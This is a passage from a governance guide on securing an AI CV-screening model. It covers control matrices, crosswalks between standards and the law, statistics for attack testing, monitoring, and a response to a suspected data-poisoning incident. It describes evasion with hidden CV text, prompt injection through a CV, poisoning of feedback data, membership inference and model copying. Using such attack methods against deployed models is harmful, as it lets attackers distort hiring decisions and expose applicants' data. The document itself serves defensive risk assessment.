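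The objection is that limits can be arbitrary and can conflict with each other. When Rivas and Frank tightened their fairness limit until the gap between men and women almost disappeared, the logistic regression's balanced accuracy under attack fell to 59.0%, lower than with ordinary training. A company that set a maximum gap and a minimum accuracy might find that no model meets both.

Another way is to measure everything on a common scale, such as money or lost interviews. This forces people to say how much each harm matters and to treat similar cases alike. If the automatic filter's mistakes are spread evenly, it looks good on a simple count of lost interviews, which it reduces from 180 to about 60.

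But the count leaves out the other 528 honest people whom the employer has treated as cheats. Assigning a value to that harm would be as arbitrary as assigning one to a lost interview. A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. The people who gain interviews don't compensate those who lose them, and many people would think it worse for an employer to reject someone wrongly than to fail to stop a cheat.

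A third approach relies on judgement. The person responsible consults those affected, considers the particular case and writes down the reasons. This can reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure, such as the problem with scanned CVs. However, rejected applicants are hard to reach, and the people who take part may not be typical. A company can also consult people after it has made up its mind. The conflict between fairness and profit that McCormack and colleagues heard about would still influence the decision.

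For the CV model, it makes sense to set a few firm limits, compare the drawbacks of the options that meet them, and use judgement for anything the comparison doesn't settle. A ban on automatic rejection for suspected cheating rules out using the filter without human review. The employer can then compare character recognition with a filter plus human review, and ask disability organisations and recent applicants about both. Whoever has the authority to decide should record which applicants might still be disadvantaged, what the format test found, and what result would lead the company to change the decision.

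## Building one control matrix

The employer has now recorded its work on the CV model in four places: the ratings in the risk register, the controls in the security team's plan, the legal duties in the compliance staff's table, and the decision about scanned CVs in meeting minutes. People can still make mistakes even if all four documents are accurate. For example, the supplier might test its model on original PDF files, and the security team might then start feeding the model text from character recognition. The supplier's test report would no longer match how the employer uses the model, but the person who files the report would have no reason to know that.

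A control matrix is a table that links each control to the risks it treats, the duties it helps to meet, its owner and the evidence that it works. Each point needs only a line or two and a link to the document that holds the details.

### Choosing the rows

The most practical row covers one control on one system, such as least privilege (AC-6) on the CV model's feedback data. It can have a single owner, and a test of it can clearly pass or fail. A company-wide row for access control would be quicker to write, but staff might mark it "done" when only 24 of 25 models have the control. A row for each law would need several owners.

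The matrix can get long, since ten controls on each of 25 models would make 250 rows. Some controls, such as the company's login system, work the same way everywhere. Kressel and colleagues call these common controls and advise organisations to check that they suit AI systems too. After that check, the company can record each one once and refer back to it. Models that can't hurt anyone keep their one-line entry in the register and need no rows in the matrix.

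A matrix that starts from controls also omits any attack that has no control, such as a false claim by the candidate who lists two skills in visible text. After filling in the matrix, the employer should check it against the risk register and add a row marked "no control" for each missing attack. Somebody then has to accept or address each of these risks.

### The columns

| Column | What to enter |
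|---|---|
| Attack code | The NIST code and the property the attack violates |
| Catalogue control | The closest control in SP 800-53 |
| Legal duty | The article, who must meet it, and how far the control helps |
| Effect on people | Who gains and who might lose, in people instead of euros |
| Owner | One named person |
| Evidence | A dated document or test result for a stated model version |
| Test threshold | The result that counts as a pass, agreed before the test |
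| Residual risk | What remains after all the controls against the same attack |
| Who may accept it | A role with the authority to do so |
| Known conflict | Any other row that this control makes harder |

Residual risk is the easiest column to get wrong, because several controls may treat the same attack. Suppose character recognition alone would stop 144 of the 180 wrongful advances a year, and a recruiter's review alone would also stop 144. Adding the two gives 288, which is more than the total of 180. Each control misses a fifth of the advances, so if the two work independently, together they miss a twenty-fifth, or about seven. They probably aren't independent, because both miss a plain lie, so the true figure would be higher. It is safer to work out the residual risk once for each attack and copy it into the row of every control that treats that attack.

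### Comparing requirements honestly

Two of the columns depend on a crosswalk. Many crosswalks put two items next to each other, such as "AC-6" and "Article 15(5)", and leave readers to guess whether the first fulfils the second or is only related to it. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for avoiding this.

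The mappers first write down who will use the crosswalk and why, what types of item it compares, which direction it maps, and how complete it will be. The employer might write: "Compliance staff need to know how far each control on the CV model helps meet each legal duty. We map from controls to duties and include only direct links."

If the two items are similar, such as two requirements from different standards, the mappers can choose one of five relationships from set theory:

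- A equals B.
- A is a subset of B, so B contains everything in A and more.
- A is a superset of B.
- A intersects with B, so they overlap but each has something the other lacks.
- A and B have no relationship.

They also have to state whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the results of carrying out the requirement. Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks that have almost the same sentence about managing identities. One has "users" where the other has "individuals", and the last few words are in a different order. The two sentences only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their own documents.

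People often chain crosswalks together to save work, but this can fail. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but the same isn't true of overlaps. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act overlaps with Article 32 of the GDPR because both cover leaks of training data. Article 32 also overlaps with a company's rule about locking up paper personnel files, but Article 15 has nothing to do with paper files.

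A control and a legal duty are different kinds of thing, so calling one a subset of the other is awkward. For such pairs, Scarfone and colleagues offer the relationship "supports", which means the control helps to achieve the duty in whole or in part. Mappers can also specify whether the control is one possible way to achieve the duty ("example of"), a necessary part of it ("integral to") or a prerequisite for it ("precedes"). Scarfone and colleagues also offer "contrary" for items that contradict each other, which is useful for the conflict column.

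If each recruitment agency can add feedback only on its own candidates, and staff and software have equally narrow access, the employer can reasonably say that it has applied AC-6 to the feedback data. Article 15(5) requires much more, since its five problems and five kinds of measure make up to 25 combinations. The access rule helps with one of these, preventing data poisoning, and only partly, since an agency can still lie about its own candidates. The duty also belongs to the supplier, while the employer runs this part of the control. An accurate entry is therefore "supports, example of, partial", with a sentence giving the reasons.

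Scarfone and colleagues recommend mapping a small sample first and having other experts review it, because one person's assumptions can easily shape the whole table. The employer could have a security engineer and a lawyer map the same ten pairs separately, then discuss the ones they disagree on.

Some differences between frameworks remain even after careful mapping. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and argues that they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they mean by risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that an organisation runs a proper management system, so it doesn't show that a particular model meets the Act. Dhiman says that treating the certificate as proof that a model complies is a category error that could have legal consequences.

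The difference in the meaning of risk affects the matrix. The CV model is high-risk under the Act because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses, however small the employer's measured losses are. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) also distinguishes the harm to society on which the Act bases severity from an organisation's own exposure. Dhiman therefore recommends recording each verdict separately, here "high-risk" and "27,000 euros", instead of averaging them.

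### Published matrices

A company can start from a published control matrix. The largest one described here is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a model security domain with 13 controls, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). It comes with a 320-question assessment, auditing guidelines, and separate advice for model providers, application providers and customers. Virtualization Review considers this supporting material more important to the release than the four controls added in it (*Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026).

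The package includes mappings to five frameworks. For three of them, Bregkou reports these results:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

The 20% in the second line means that the EU AI Act fully covers 50 of the matrix's 247 controls, not that the matrix covers 20% of the Act. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) takes each control in the matrix and looks for it in the Act, so a duty in the Act that no control touched wouldn't change any of the three numbers. A company that wants to know which duties it hasn't met has to start from the Act and work back to the controls.

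Bregkou's alignment ratings reflect judgement as well as counts. She rates the matrix's alignment with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, as "High", although 42% of the controls have a full gap there. That is more than for the AI Act, which she rates "Moderate". She reasons, sensibly, that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of the 104 missing controls, such as physical security, to other standards.

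The AI Exchange, a free online guide from the software security organisation OWASP, is smaller and easier to start with. Its *AI Security Overview* links over 50 controls to threats, which it arranges by what the attacker harms and where the attack takes place. It classes evasion, for instance, as an attack on the integrity of a model's behaviour through its input. The guide includes questions that help a company rule out threats that don't matter to it. One of its examples of indirect prompt injection is a system that puts somebody's CV into a prompt, as the employer's does. OWASP also warns that many controls are expensive and can make a model work less well.

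The AI Exchange's legal and standards mappings are less complete. Its contributors wrote 70 pages for the draft European standard prEN 18282, but the guide's roadmap still lists mapping to NIST and MITRE's ATLAS as work to do. The employer would have to add the SP 800-53 codes itself.

Neither source fully combines technical, ethical and legal risk. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix* includes algorithmic bias among the risks that call for new controls. But the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* lists only five attributes for each control (type, ownership, place in the architecture, life cycle stage and threat category), and none records whom the control might harm. OWASP covers privacy and includes bias testing as a control, but leaves discrimination that happens without an attack to other specialists.

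Some other attempts cover more ground in less detail. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), from a security group for financial companies, lists "biases" and "ethics" next to prompt injection and model theft. However, it defines ethics as a failure to credit the sources of generated content, and it lets each company set its own risk tolerance. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) combines checks on governance, on measurable properties such as bias and robustness, and on environmental impact. It comes closest to covering all three kinds of risk, but its legal crosswalk is illustrative and doesn't go article by article.

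These works provide little evidence that a matrix improves security. Bregkou reports how the controls map to other documents, not how often attacks succeed against companies that use them. Dhiman acknowledges that his scheme has not had a field trial. The trial he proposes would measure how much duplication the scheme removes and the rate at which it detects gaps, but not whether it stops attacks. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for transport systems, criticises an earlier proposal, which was based on more than 100 frameworks, for lacking a software prototype and quantitative validation.

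*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes Credo AI's Unified Control Framework, which has 50 risk scenarios and 42 controls, as validated against Colorado's AI Act. Such validation can show that the controls correspond to the law, but not that they stop attackers. A better test would be to give similar companies the same budget, have only some of them use a matrix, and compare how often the same attacks succeed a year later.

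The employer can still use the AI Exchange to find threats it has missed, and the CSA's matrix to help divide work with the supplier. NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions in its overlays as they need. The employer will have to write the columns for people, acceptance and conflicts itself.

### Four rows for the CV model

The matrix has ten columns, too many to fit on a page, so each row appears below as a column. The thresholds are the employer's own choices.

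| | Reading visible text only | Protecting feedback data | Limiting queries | Obtaining the supplier's test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control on the CV model | Character recognition reads each page as an image | Agencies can add feedback only on their own candidates; staff check it against personnel records | Trial customers get 200 queries and see decisions, not scores | The supplier reports its test results after each retraining |
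| Attack code | .022, .025 (integrity) | .013, .023, .024 (integrity or availability) | .031, .033 (confidentiality) | All those in the other three rows |
| Catalogue control | SI-10, after a CM-4 analysis | AC-6 | SC-5(3), SC-7(10) | SA-11(2), SA-15(1) |
| Legal duty | Doesn't fulfil the supplier's duty under Article 15 of the AI Act | Partly supports Article 15 (supplier) and GDPR Article 32 (both) | Partly supports Article 15 (supplier) and GDPR Article 32 (both) | Evidence on Article 15 (supplier) and GDPR Article 32 (both) |
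| Effect on people | Frees 144 interviews a year; may misread scans and accented names | Protects other agencies' candidates | Protects people whose CVs are in the training data | Can show which groups an attack or defence hurts most |
| Owner | Recruitment systems manager | Personnel data manager | Contract manager; the supplier runs the control | Contract manager |
| Evidence | Evasion test and format test | Access list, log of checks | Supplier's settings and test report | Report with version, attempts, successes and attacker's knowledge |
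| Test threshold | At most 3% of attacks succeed; no format changes the average score by more than 0.02 | No agency account can change another's data; checks find 18 of 20 planted false records | An attacker guesses membership correctly at most 55% of the time, where chance is 50% | Report arrives within 30 days and covers all five problems in Article 15(5) |
| Residual risk | €5,400 and 36 wrongful advances a year | €20,000 a year (range €5,000 to €100,000); 600 lost interviews if it happens | €15,000 a year until a test justifies a lower figure | Doesn't lower any loss by itself |
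| Who may accept it | Head of recruitment for the money, applicant panel for the harm | Board for the money, applicant panel for the harm | Board for the money, applicant panel for the harm | Same people as in the row the evidence is for |
| Known conflict | Supplier tests on original PDFs | Clean copies of the training data give thieves another target | Testers need many queries and exact scores | Depends on how the first and third controls work |

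The residual risk for feedback data assumes that the control halves the original 40,000 euros, which nobody has shown yet. The employer claims no reduction for limiting queries. Anyone who could see exact scores would need only three queries to copy the toy model, well under the cap of 200. Hiding the scores is therefore the more important half of that control, but its effect on the real model is unknown until the supplier tests it.

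Filling in the last row of the table reveals problems that were hard to see in the separate documents. The supplier's evasion results come from PDF files, so they don't apply to a model that receives text from character recognition. The employer can ask the supplier to repeat the test on such text or run it itself on a test copy. Query limits would stop the employer's own testers after 200 attempts, so the contract should give them a separate account with a higher limit and exact scores. That account needs its own protection, because an attacker who took it over would gain the extra queries and exact scores that the limits are meant to withhold.

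The clean copy of the training data lets the supplier recover from poisoning, but it also holds thousands of people's CVs. If someone has the right to have their CV deleted, the deletion must cover the clean copy too, or a later recovery could bring the CV back into the model.

### Who may accept what remains

OWASP's advice on residual risk is that "you need to be able to accept the risks that remain", and in a company it matters a great deal who accepts them.

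The person whose budget would pay for a financial loss should be the one who accepts the risk, up to a limit. The employer could let the head of recruitment accept an expected loss of up to 30,000 euros a year if no single event could cost more than 100,000. The finance director could accept single events of up to 1 million euros, and anything larger would go to the board. The residual risk from poisoning averages only 20,000 euros a year, which is within the head of recruitment's annual limit, but it would go to the board because one attack could cost 2 million. Whoever owns a control shouldn't also accept the risk it leaves, since that would let people approve their own work.

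Harm to applicants is different because the people who bear it have no say and don't share in the savings. A recruitment manager who can save 10,000 euros by dropping the format test is badly placed to judge whether applicants with scanned CVs should bear the risk. The employer could give this decision to a small panel chaired by a director who isn't responsible for recruitment costs, with an employee representative and someone from outside, perhaps from a disability organisation. The chair would sign the decision personally, so that one person is accountable for it. The data protection officer should advise the panel but not sign, because the GDPR tasks that officer with advising on such decisions and monitoring them.

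The panel also shouldn't be able to approve automatic rejection for suspected cheating, which the employer has already ruled out. Every risk acceptance should include an end date and the evidence that would reopen it, such as a format test in which accented names lower scores by more than 0.02 points.

Nobody in the company may accept a breach of the law, even if compliance costs more than the expected fine. Suppose that proper access controls for stored CVs cost 30,000 euros, and a manager estimates a 2% chance of a 500,000-euro fine without them. The expected fine is only 10,000 euros, but under the GDPR the company owes this protection to the applicants, and a manager can't waive their rights by signing a risk acceptance form. Signing could also lead to a larger fine, because authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional when they set the amount. The company has to fix the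 problem, stop the processing or show that the law permits it.

A remaining risk can still be lawful. Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't require perfect security, so a company can comply with it and still face some chance of a leak. The law can also be unclear, as it is on whether a dishonest agency counts as an "unauthorised third party". A senior manager may act on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion about such a question, and the matrix should link to that opinion. The entry would then be "lawful in our lawyer's view, uncertain" rather than "unlawful, accepted".

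If a supplier won't explain how it treats a risk, OWASP gives the customer three choices: accept the risk, add its own protection or avoid the supplier. For the CV model, the same people would decide as for any other risk, but they could not accept the risk if the employer needs the missing information to meet its own legal duties.

### What coordination costs

The matrix takes time from people who are already busy. If five people hold three two-hour meetings to agree on the four rows, and writing and mapping take another 40 hours, building it takes 70 hours and costs 4,200 euros at 60 euros an hour. If the same five people then meet for 90 minutes every quarter to keep the rows current, and collecting evidence takes five hours a row each year, maintaining it takes 50 hours and costs 3,000 euros a year.

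That is reasonable for the CV model, given its expected loss of 82,000 euros. But giving all 25 models the same treatment would cost about 75,000 euros a year, and most of them could never cause losses on that scale. The employer should start with one or two important models and add others only when someone can name a decision that the extra rows would improve.

Mapping each of the AI Act's 113 articles against all 247 controls in the CSA's matrix would mean comparing 27,911 pairs, which would take 465 hours at a minute each. The employer's four rows and the six duties on its own list make 24 pairs, which two people can finish in an afternoon. Scarfone and colleagues advise against mapping at the finest possible level just because it is possible, and suggest recording only the strongest direct relationships.

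The group also needs a shared vocabulary, partly because prEN 18282 uses "control" more narrowly than the security team does. Even specialist guides confuse terms. OWASP lists "transfer learning" as a way to transfer risk to a third party, but it is a training technique that reuses a model built for another task. A one-page glossary would prevent some of these mistakes, provided the lawyer and the data scientists both help write it.

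A supplier may charge for extra tests or a special account, and it may refuse to change the terms until the contract is renewed. Until then, the employer should leave the evidence cell empty rather than cite the supplier's brochure.

### Objections to a single matrix

Critics can argue that a matrix turns judgement into box-ticking. People who have to fill in ten cells will find something to put in each, and an auditor who sees a full table may not look any further. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that, under the Unified Control Framework, a control may match the right regulation perfectly without anyone carrying it out.

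The best protection is to treat the table as a list of claims to check. An auditor can pick a row and test it, for example by logging in as a recruitment agency and trying to change another agency's feedback. Staff also need permission to write "unknown", and managers shouldn't reward them for full tables. These steps reduce the problem but don't remove it, because anything with a numerical threshold will tend to get more attention than a concern that people can only describe, such as whether applicants find it degrading that software reads their CVs.

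The employer's matrix lists euros, lost interviews and legal duties separately and has no total, which avoids the valid objection that a single score hides incomparable harms. Seeing them side by side may still encourage managers to trade one against another, and the figures in euros will usually look the most reliable. Separate signatures help because the head of recruitment can't accept a harm to applicants, however much money it would save.

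A matrix also goes out of date quickly. The EU postponed its high-risk rules only days before they were due to apply, and Dhiman notes that in 2026 Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act, which Credo AI had checked its framework against. Suppose each row depends on five outside facts, such as a legal deadline, a catalogue code and a contract term, and each fact has a 10% chance of changing each year. The chance that none of them changes is 0.9^5, or 59%, so about 100 rows in a 250-row matrix would need correcting every year. The CV model's rows would all need checking anyway, because the supplier retrains the model annually.

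The matrix is easier to correct if the date on which Article 15 starts to apply is stored once and linked to the rows that use it. A lawyer can then update all of them with one change. Dhiman recommends keeping the legal details separate from the more stable areas of governance for the same reason. The rows should also give the version of every source, so that a reader can tell an outdated entry from a wrong one.

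Because of these problems, some organisations prefer separate but linked registers for security, law and effects on people. Specialists can then keep the detail they need and update it at their own pace. Separate registers also make it easier to restrict access to sensitive material, such as a lawyer's frank opinion about a possible breach or instructions for fooling the model, which shouldn't be widely accessible. OWASP describes a similar division, in which AI governance covers both the risks that AI systems create and the risks to them, while the security management system handles security assessments.

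The disadvantage of linking separate registers is that links break, and having separate registers was the employer's original problem. The registers work only if every control has the same identification number in each one and somebody is responsible for resolving differences. Software can then generate the matrix from them and show each reader only the parts they are allowed to see.

One spreadsheet is probably better for an employer with a handful of important models, because five people can read all of it and debate it in a meeting. A bank with hundreds of models would do better with linked registers. Either can test its arrangement by changing one fact, such as the version number of the CV model, and measuring how long the owners of all four rows take to find out.

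## Testing controls, monitoring models and handling incidents

In the employer's matrix, the control that reads only a CV's visible text passes if at most 3% of attacks succeed. That 3% is still an assumption. To replace it with evidence, the employer has to attack its own system and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim in a defined test.

### Planning the test

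The plan should state what the attacker knows, what he has access to and how much time or money he can spend. An ordinary applicant knows that software reads his CV. He can send one CV per vacancy, learns only whether he gets an interview, and might spend an evening on it with a chatbot's help. A trial customer of the supplier can make 200 queries, and a recruitment agency can add training records. A control that stops one of these attackers may do nothing against another, so each attacker needs a separate test.

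A company can sensibly give its tester a little more knowledge than most attackers have. For example, it could tell the tester that it uses character recognition, since former staff might mention this online. A report on AI security testing from ETSI, a European standards body, groups attack techniques by the knowledge they require, which can help a company decide which ones its tester should try.

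The choice of attacks matters just as much. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from a typical one, but it defines model evasion more broadly. A tester who used only the narrow definition might swap a few synonyms and never try adding a hidden paragraph that lists 50 skills.

Suppose the employer writes 300 fictional CVs, each in an honest and a manipulated version. The manipulated version adds hidden text in 240 of them and visible false skills in the other 60. This split reflects the employer's guess about what applicants do. An attack succeeds if the manipulated version would have ranked in last year's top 6,000 and the honest version would not.

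The employer should set acceptance criteria before the test starts, even though they come last in the draft standard's clause on testing. Otherwise a manager who sees 12 successes may decide after the fact that 4% is acceptable. The employer should also run all 300 CVs without the control, because the 15% success rate it has been using is also an assumption.

To test its controls against poisoning, the employer can plant 20 false records in a copy of the feedback data and see how many its staff find. The supplier can then retrain a copy of the model with increasing numbers of false records to see how many it takes to change the ranking. Nobody should run either test on the live system.

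### What 9 successes in 300 attempts mean

Suppose 45 of the 300 attacks succeed without the control and 9 succeed with it. The rates are 15% and 3%, so the control passes. But another 300 CVs of the same kind would probably have given slightly different results. A confidence interval shows how much difference chance could make. The Wilson interval, which works well when successes are rare, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

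where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. If the employer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

At a 5.6% success rate, about 67 of the 1,200 applicants who try to manipulate the model each year would succeed, instead of 180. The control would prevent 113 wrongful advances and save about 16,950 euros, still well above its cost of 10,000 euros.

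The rate without the control is also uncertain, with an interval of 11.4% to 19.5%. If the true rates were 11.4% without the control and 5.6% with it, the control would prevent about 70 wrongful advances. It must prevent 67 to pay for itself, so it would only just be worth buying. Both rates are unlikely to lie at the unfavourable ends of their intervals.

A test with no successes doesn't show that attacks are impossible. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 trials would still give no successes about one time in twenty, as with the random check of 300 CVs. When none of n independent trials succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate p at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is 5% when p is about 3/n. For the employer, a rate of 1% would mean 12 wrongful advances a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

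The right pass mark depends on what the employer wants to know:

| Question | Most successes allowed in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| Is the rate clearly below 9.4%, where the control stops paying for itself? | 18 |
| Is the observed rate at most 3%? | 9 |
| Is the true rate clearly below 3%? | 3 |

"Clearly" here means that the whole Wilson interval lies below the limit.

With a pass mark of 9, a control whose true rate is exactly 3% would fail about two tests in five. A worse control, with a true rate of 5%, would pass only about 6.5% of the time. But if the employer ran five separate tests and reported the best, the worse control would have a 29% chance of passing. The records should therefore include every test.

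These calculations assume the trials are independent. If the tester makes 30 slightly different copies of each of ten CVs, the copies will tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, the usual correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1, giving the equivalent of about 77 independent trials. A result of zero successes would then be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, rather than the 1% for 300 independent trials.

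Sample size matters for membership inference too. With 100 guesses, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the employer's pass mark of 55% from the 50% expected by chance. It takes about 1,600 guesses to reduce the margin to 2.5 points. Even then, the average could be near 50% while the attacker identifies a few people with unusual CVs almost every time, so the tester should report results for those people separately.

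### Attackers who adapt

The interval of 1.6% to 5.6% applies only to attacks like those in the test, in the same proportions. If all nine successes came from the 60 CVs with visible false skills and none from the 240 with hidden text, then the control stopped the hidden text but did nothing about the false skills, which still succeed 15% of the time.

Applicants may eventually learn that hidden text no longer works and switch to visible lies. If visible lies rose from a fifth to half of all attempts, the overall success rate would rise from 3% to 7.5%. If they exceeded about 63% of attempts, the control would cost more than it saved. If everyone switched, the success rate would return to 15%. The original interval, though still correct for the attacks in the test, would no longer describe the attacks the employer faced.

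In an adaptive test, the tester tries to anticipate this by learning how the control works and changing the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. If the control uses character recognition, the tester might find that the software reads pale grey margin text that most recruiters would overlook. Finding this could be more useful to the employer than another 300 trials with white text.

In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of more than 300 works on AI governance, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that defences designed for fixed attacks often perform worse against adaptive or unfamiliar ones. They recommend testing high-risk systems with adaptive attacks before deployment, both with and without knowledge of the model's workings. They give no typical drop in performance, so a company can't use their conclusion to adjust its own test results, but it is still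 a good reason to distrust a supplier's report that covers only a standard list of attacks.

An attacker's chance of success also rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of succeeding, someone who makes 20 has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). An applicant who sends a different manipulated CV to each of five vacancies has a 14% chance. The test report should therefore give the success rate per attacker as well as per attempt.

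The employer needs both the fixed set of 300 CVs, to compare one version of the system with the next, and the adaptive test, to look for new weaknesses. A useful adaptive result might be "the tester got past the control after two days and 40 attempts", but the employer cannot use it to calculate a confidence interval for all future attackers.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to only one version of the system, so the employer has to repeat its tests. The schedule for RA-5 scans in NIST's outline includes a scan after every significant change, and it would suit attack tests too. NIST adds that the frequency of leakage tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how important the system is.

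The outline leaves each company to decide which changes are significant. The employer could require a full test after every retraining, change to character recognition, new source of feedback or change of supplier. It should also require one after a change by the supplier's own suppliers, such as a new version of a language model that the CV model builds on.

The employer may not hear about every change. To detect one, it can submit a fixed set of reference CVs each week, such as the 100 fictional ones from its format test, using a test account that returns scores. The scores should normally match the previous week's if nothing has changed. If they differ, the employer can ask the supplier why and repeat the full test. This check costs very little, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the reference CVs contains the trigger.

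### What to monitor

Between tests, monitoring can reveal attacks that the tester didn't think of. The NIST outline suggests that companies look for activity outside a model's normal limits and send alerts to the right staff according to severity. For the CV model, four things are worth watching:

| What to watch | Possible sign of an attack | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trial customers' queries | Many CVs that differ in only one detail | A customer is checking the model for bias |
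| Incoming CVs | More files contain text that isn't visible on the page | More applicants are scanning paper CVs |
| Scores | Many more CVs than usual score very highly | A new advert has attracted better candidates |
| Feedback data | One agency reports that almost all its recruits did well | The agency now fills only one type of job |

Failed attacks are worth recording too. NIST points out that a command sent to a model may fail to run but still help an attacker refine his strategy. The employer could count the CVs from which character recognition removes a hidden list of skills or a hidden instruction, without keeping extra copies of them. Within a year, this would give it a much better estimate of the share of applicants who try to manipulate the model than its current guess of 2%.

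A simple calculation can help the employer decide whether feedback data needs investigating. Suppose 70% of agency recruits normally do well, but one agency reports success for 38 of its 40. If its recruits were typical, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 1 in 10,000. The employer checks 20 agencies, so the chance that at least one would produce such a result by luck is about 1 in 500. That is unusual enough to investigate, although the agency may just be good at its job.

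### Drift, attacks and false alarms

The data a model receives can change without any attack. This change, called drift, can make the model less accurate. For example, if more people start using chatbots to write their CVs, the average CV may list more of the skills in the job advert.

The reference CVs help identify the cause of a change in scores. If their scores stay the same while real applicants' scores rise, the applicants have changed and the model probably hasn't. If the reference scores change but the supplier has reported no update, someone may have altered the model or the software that prepares its input.

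Checking who benefits also helps. Chatbots should affect applicants from every source, so a rise limited to one agency's candidates is more suspicious. The employer can then compare its own personnel records with that agency's feedback. None of these checks can prove intent, because a patient attacker could add a few false records each year to make the change look like drift, and an honest agency could make clerical errors that happen to help its candidates.

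While the question is open, the employer can protect applicants by pausing the model and having recruiters read every CV. It receives about 164 CVs a day, so this would cost around 330 euros a day.

False alarms can still become expensive across a whole company. If 25 models each have four daily checks, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get 365 false alarms a year. Investigating them at two hours each and 60 euros an hour will cost 43,800 euros, and staff will probably start closing alerts without reading them. Raising the alarm thresholds enough to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the cost to 4,380 euros, but the checks would miss more attacks.

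Because feedback arrives only once a year, it is better to check each of the 20 agencies once a year, just before retraining. A 1% false alarm rate would then produce one false alarm every five years on average. The employer expects a seriously harmful poisoning attack about once in 50 years, so there would still be about ten false alarms for each such attack. When an alarm occurs, the employer should therefore first ask the agency for an explanation, not accuse it of fraud.

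### A suspected poisoning, step by step

Suppose the supplier retrains the CV model in January, before the employer has introduced its checks on feedback. On 1 July, an analyst notices that one agency's candidates received 350 of the 3,000 interviews in the past six months, when they normally get about 150. Other agencies that recruit for the same jobs have had no similar rise.

The analyst calls the incident manager, who writes down the time because some legal deadlines may start then. The manager stops the automatic invitations, suspends the agency's access to the feedback data and informs the supplier. Recruiters start reading all new CVs themselves.

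The employer and the supplier next preserve the evidence. The employer normally deletes rejected applicants' CVs after six months, so January's are about to be deleted. With the data protection officer's advice, it suspends the deletion for this investigation. The supplier makes read-only copies of the current model, its training data, the feedback files and the access logs. It also records a fingerprint of each file so it can later show that nobody has altered the copies. Retraining the model straight away might destroy the best evidence of what had happened.

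The investigators then compare the agency's 240 feedback records with personnel files and find that 70 describe people who left within weeks as successful. The supplier trains a second model on the same data without the agency's records, and the advantage for the agency's candidates disappears. This is good evidence that the records caused the problem, but it doesn't show whether someone at the agency lied or filled in the wrong column.

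Meanwhile, the supplier restores the last version of the model that passed its tests, which predates the January retraining. That version may also be compromised, because the agency sent feedback in earlier years too. The employer therefore checks the older feedback and reruns the evasion test before recruiters rely on the model's scores. If the old version fails, recruiters continue working by hand until the supplier can train a new one.

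Restoring the model doesn't help the people it has already rejected. The employer scores the past six months' 30,000 applications with the clean model and finds 600 rejected applicants who would have received an interview. A recruiter reads their CVs, since the clean model can make mistakes too. This takes 30 hours and costs 1,200 euros. Interviewing all 600 would cost another 90,000 euros, and some of the jobs will already have gone to other people. The employer could offer those applicants an interview for the next similar vacancy.

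It should not automatically punish the people who got interviews because of the poisoning. Many won't have known about it, and some will never have dealt with the agency, because the model also favoured other applicants whose CVs resembled those of the agency's candidates.

The employer then writes to the 600 applicants, explaining in plain language that incorrect data affected the ranking, what it has done in response, and how to ask for a human review. The letter shouldn't name the agency or call the incident an attack unless the evidence supports that.

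### Reporting deadlines

Several laws may require a report, and their deadlines differ. All the periods in the table are maximums, and most run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 days if someone has died; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
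| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that decides how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the authority; without undue delay to the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations the directive covers | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month after the notification |

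Under the AI Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination at work. If the agency placed mostly young men and the poisoned model therefore rejected women and older people, the supplier would probably have to report the incident. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which is another reason to keep a copy of the poisoned model.

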